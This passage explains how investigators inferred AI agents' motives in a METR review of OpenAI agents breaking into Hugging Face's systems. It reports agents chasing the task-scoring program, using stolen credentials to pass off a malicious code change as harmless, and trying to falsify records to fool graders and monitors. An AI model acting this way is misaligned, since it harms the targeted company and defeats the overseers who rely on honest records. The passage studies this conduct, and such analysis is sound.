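Investigators can also infer an AI system's motives from what it writes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

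This was far too much for three people to read, so they had other AI agents search it. To find out why agents joined the attack, they took 100 that joined in the busiest hour and had the analysis agents label every motive each one expressed. The labels included an interest in the program that would score the agent's task (97 agents), in solutions or other agents' transcripts (89), in shared infrastructure or credentials (66) and in helping its peers (21). The analysis agents judged that the scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of the 100.

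METR did not have time to check these labels closely and gives reasons to be cautious about them. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described the change as something harmless. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

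A system's stated reasons can also be poor evidence of what drives it, as with the therapy chatbot that justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. How far to trust stated reasons depends partly on training. If raters scored a model's written reasoning, training could make reassuring reasoning more common, and the reasoning might acquire the function of misleading them. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, which makes that reasoning better evidence than it would otherwise be.

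METR could not have applied the functional test. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training, and METR could not run that model to see what it would do in other situations. OpenAI reviewed its own training runs for a separate report and found that unwanted behaviour had earned rewards and become more common.

The two methods can disagree about the same conduct. Some agents tried to falsify the record of their actions and wrote that they were doing so to fool the scoring program. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it found changed what its graders or monitors saw. If that is right, the tampering had never earned a reward by misleading them, so on a strict selected-effects view, misleading was not its function. But an investigator who read the agents' reasoning would conclude that they were trying to deceive.
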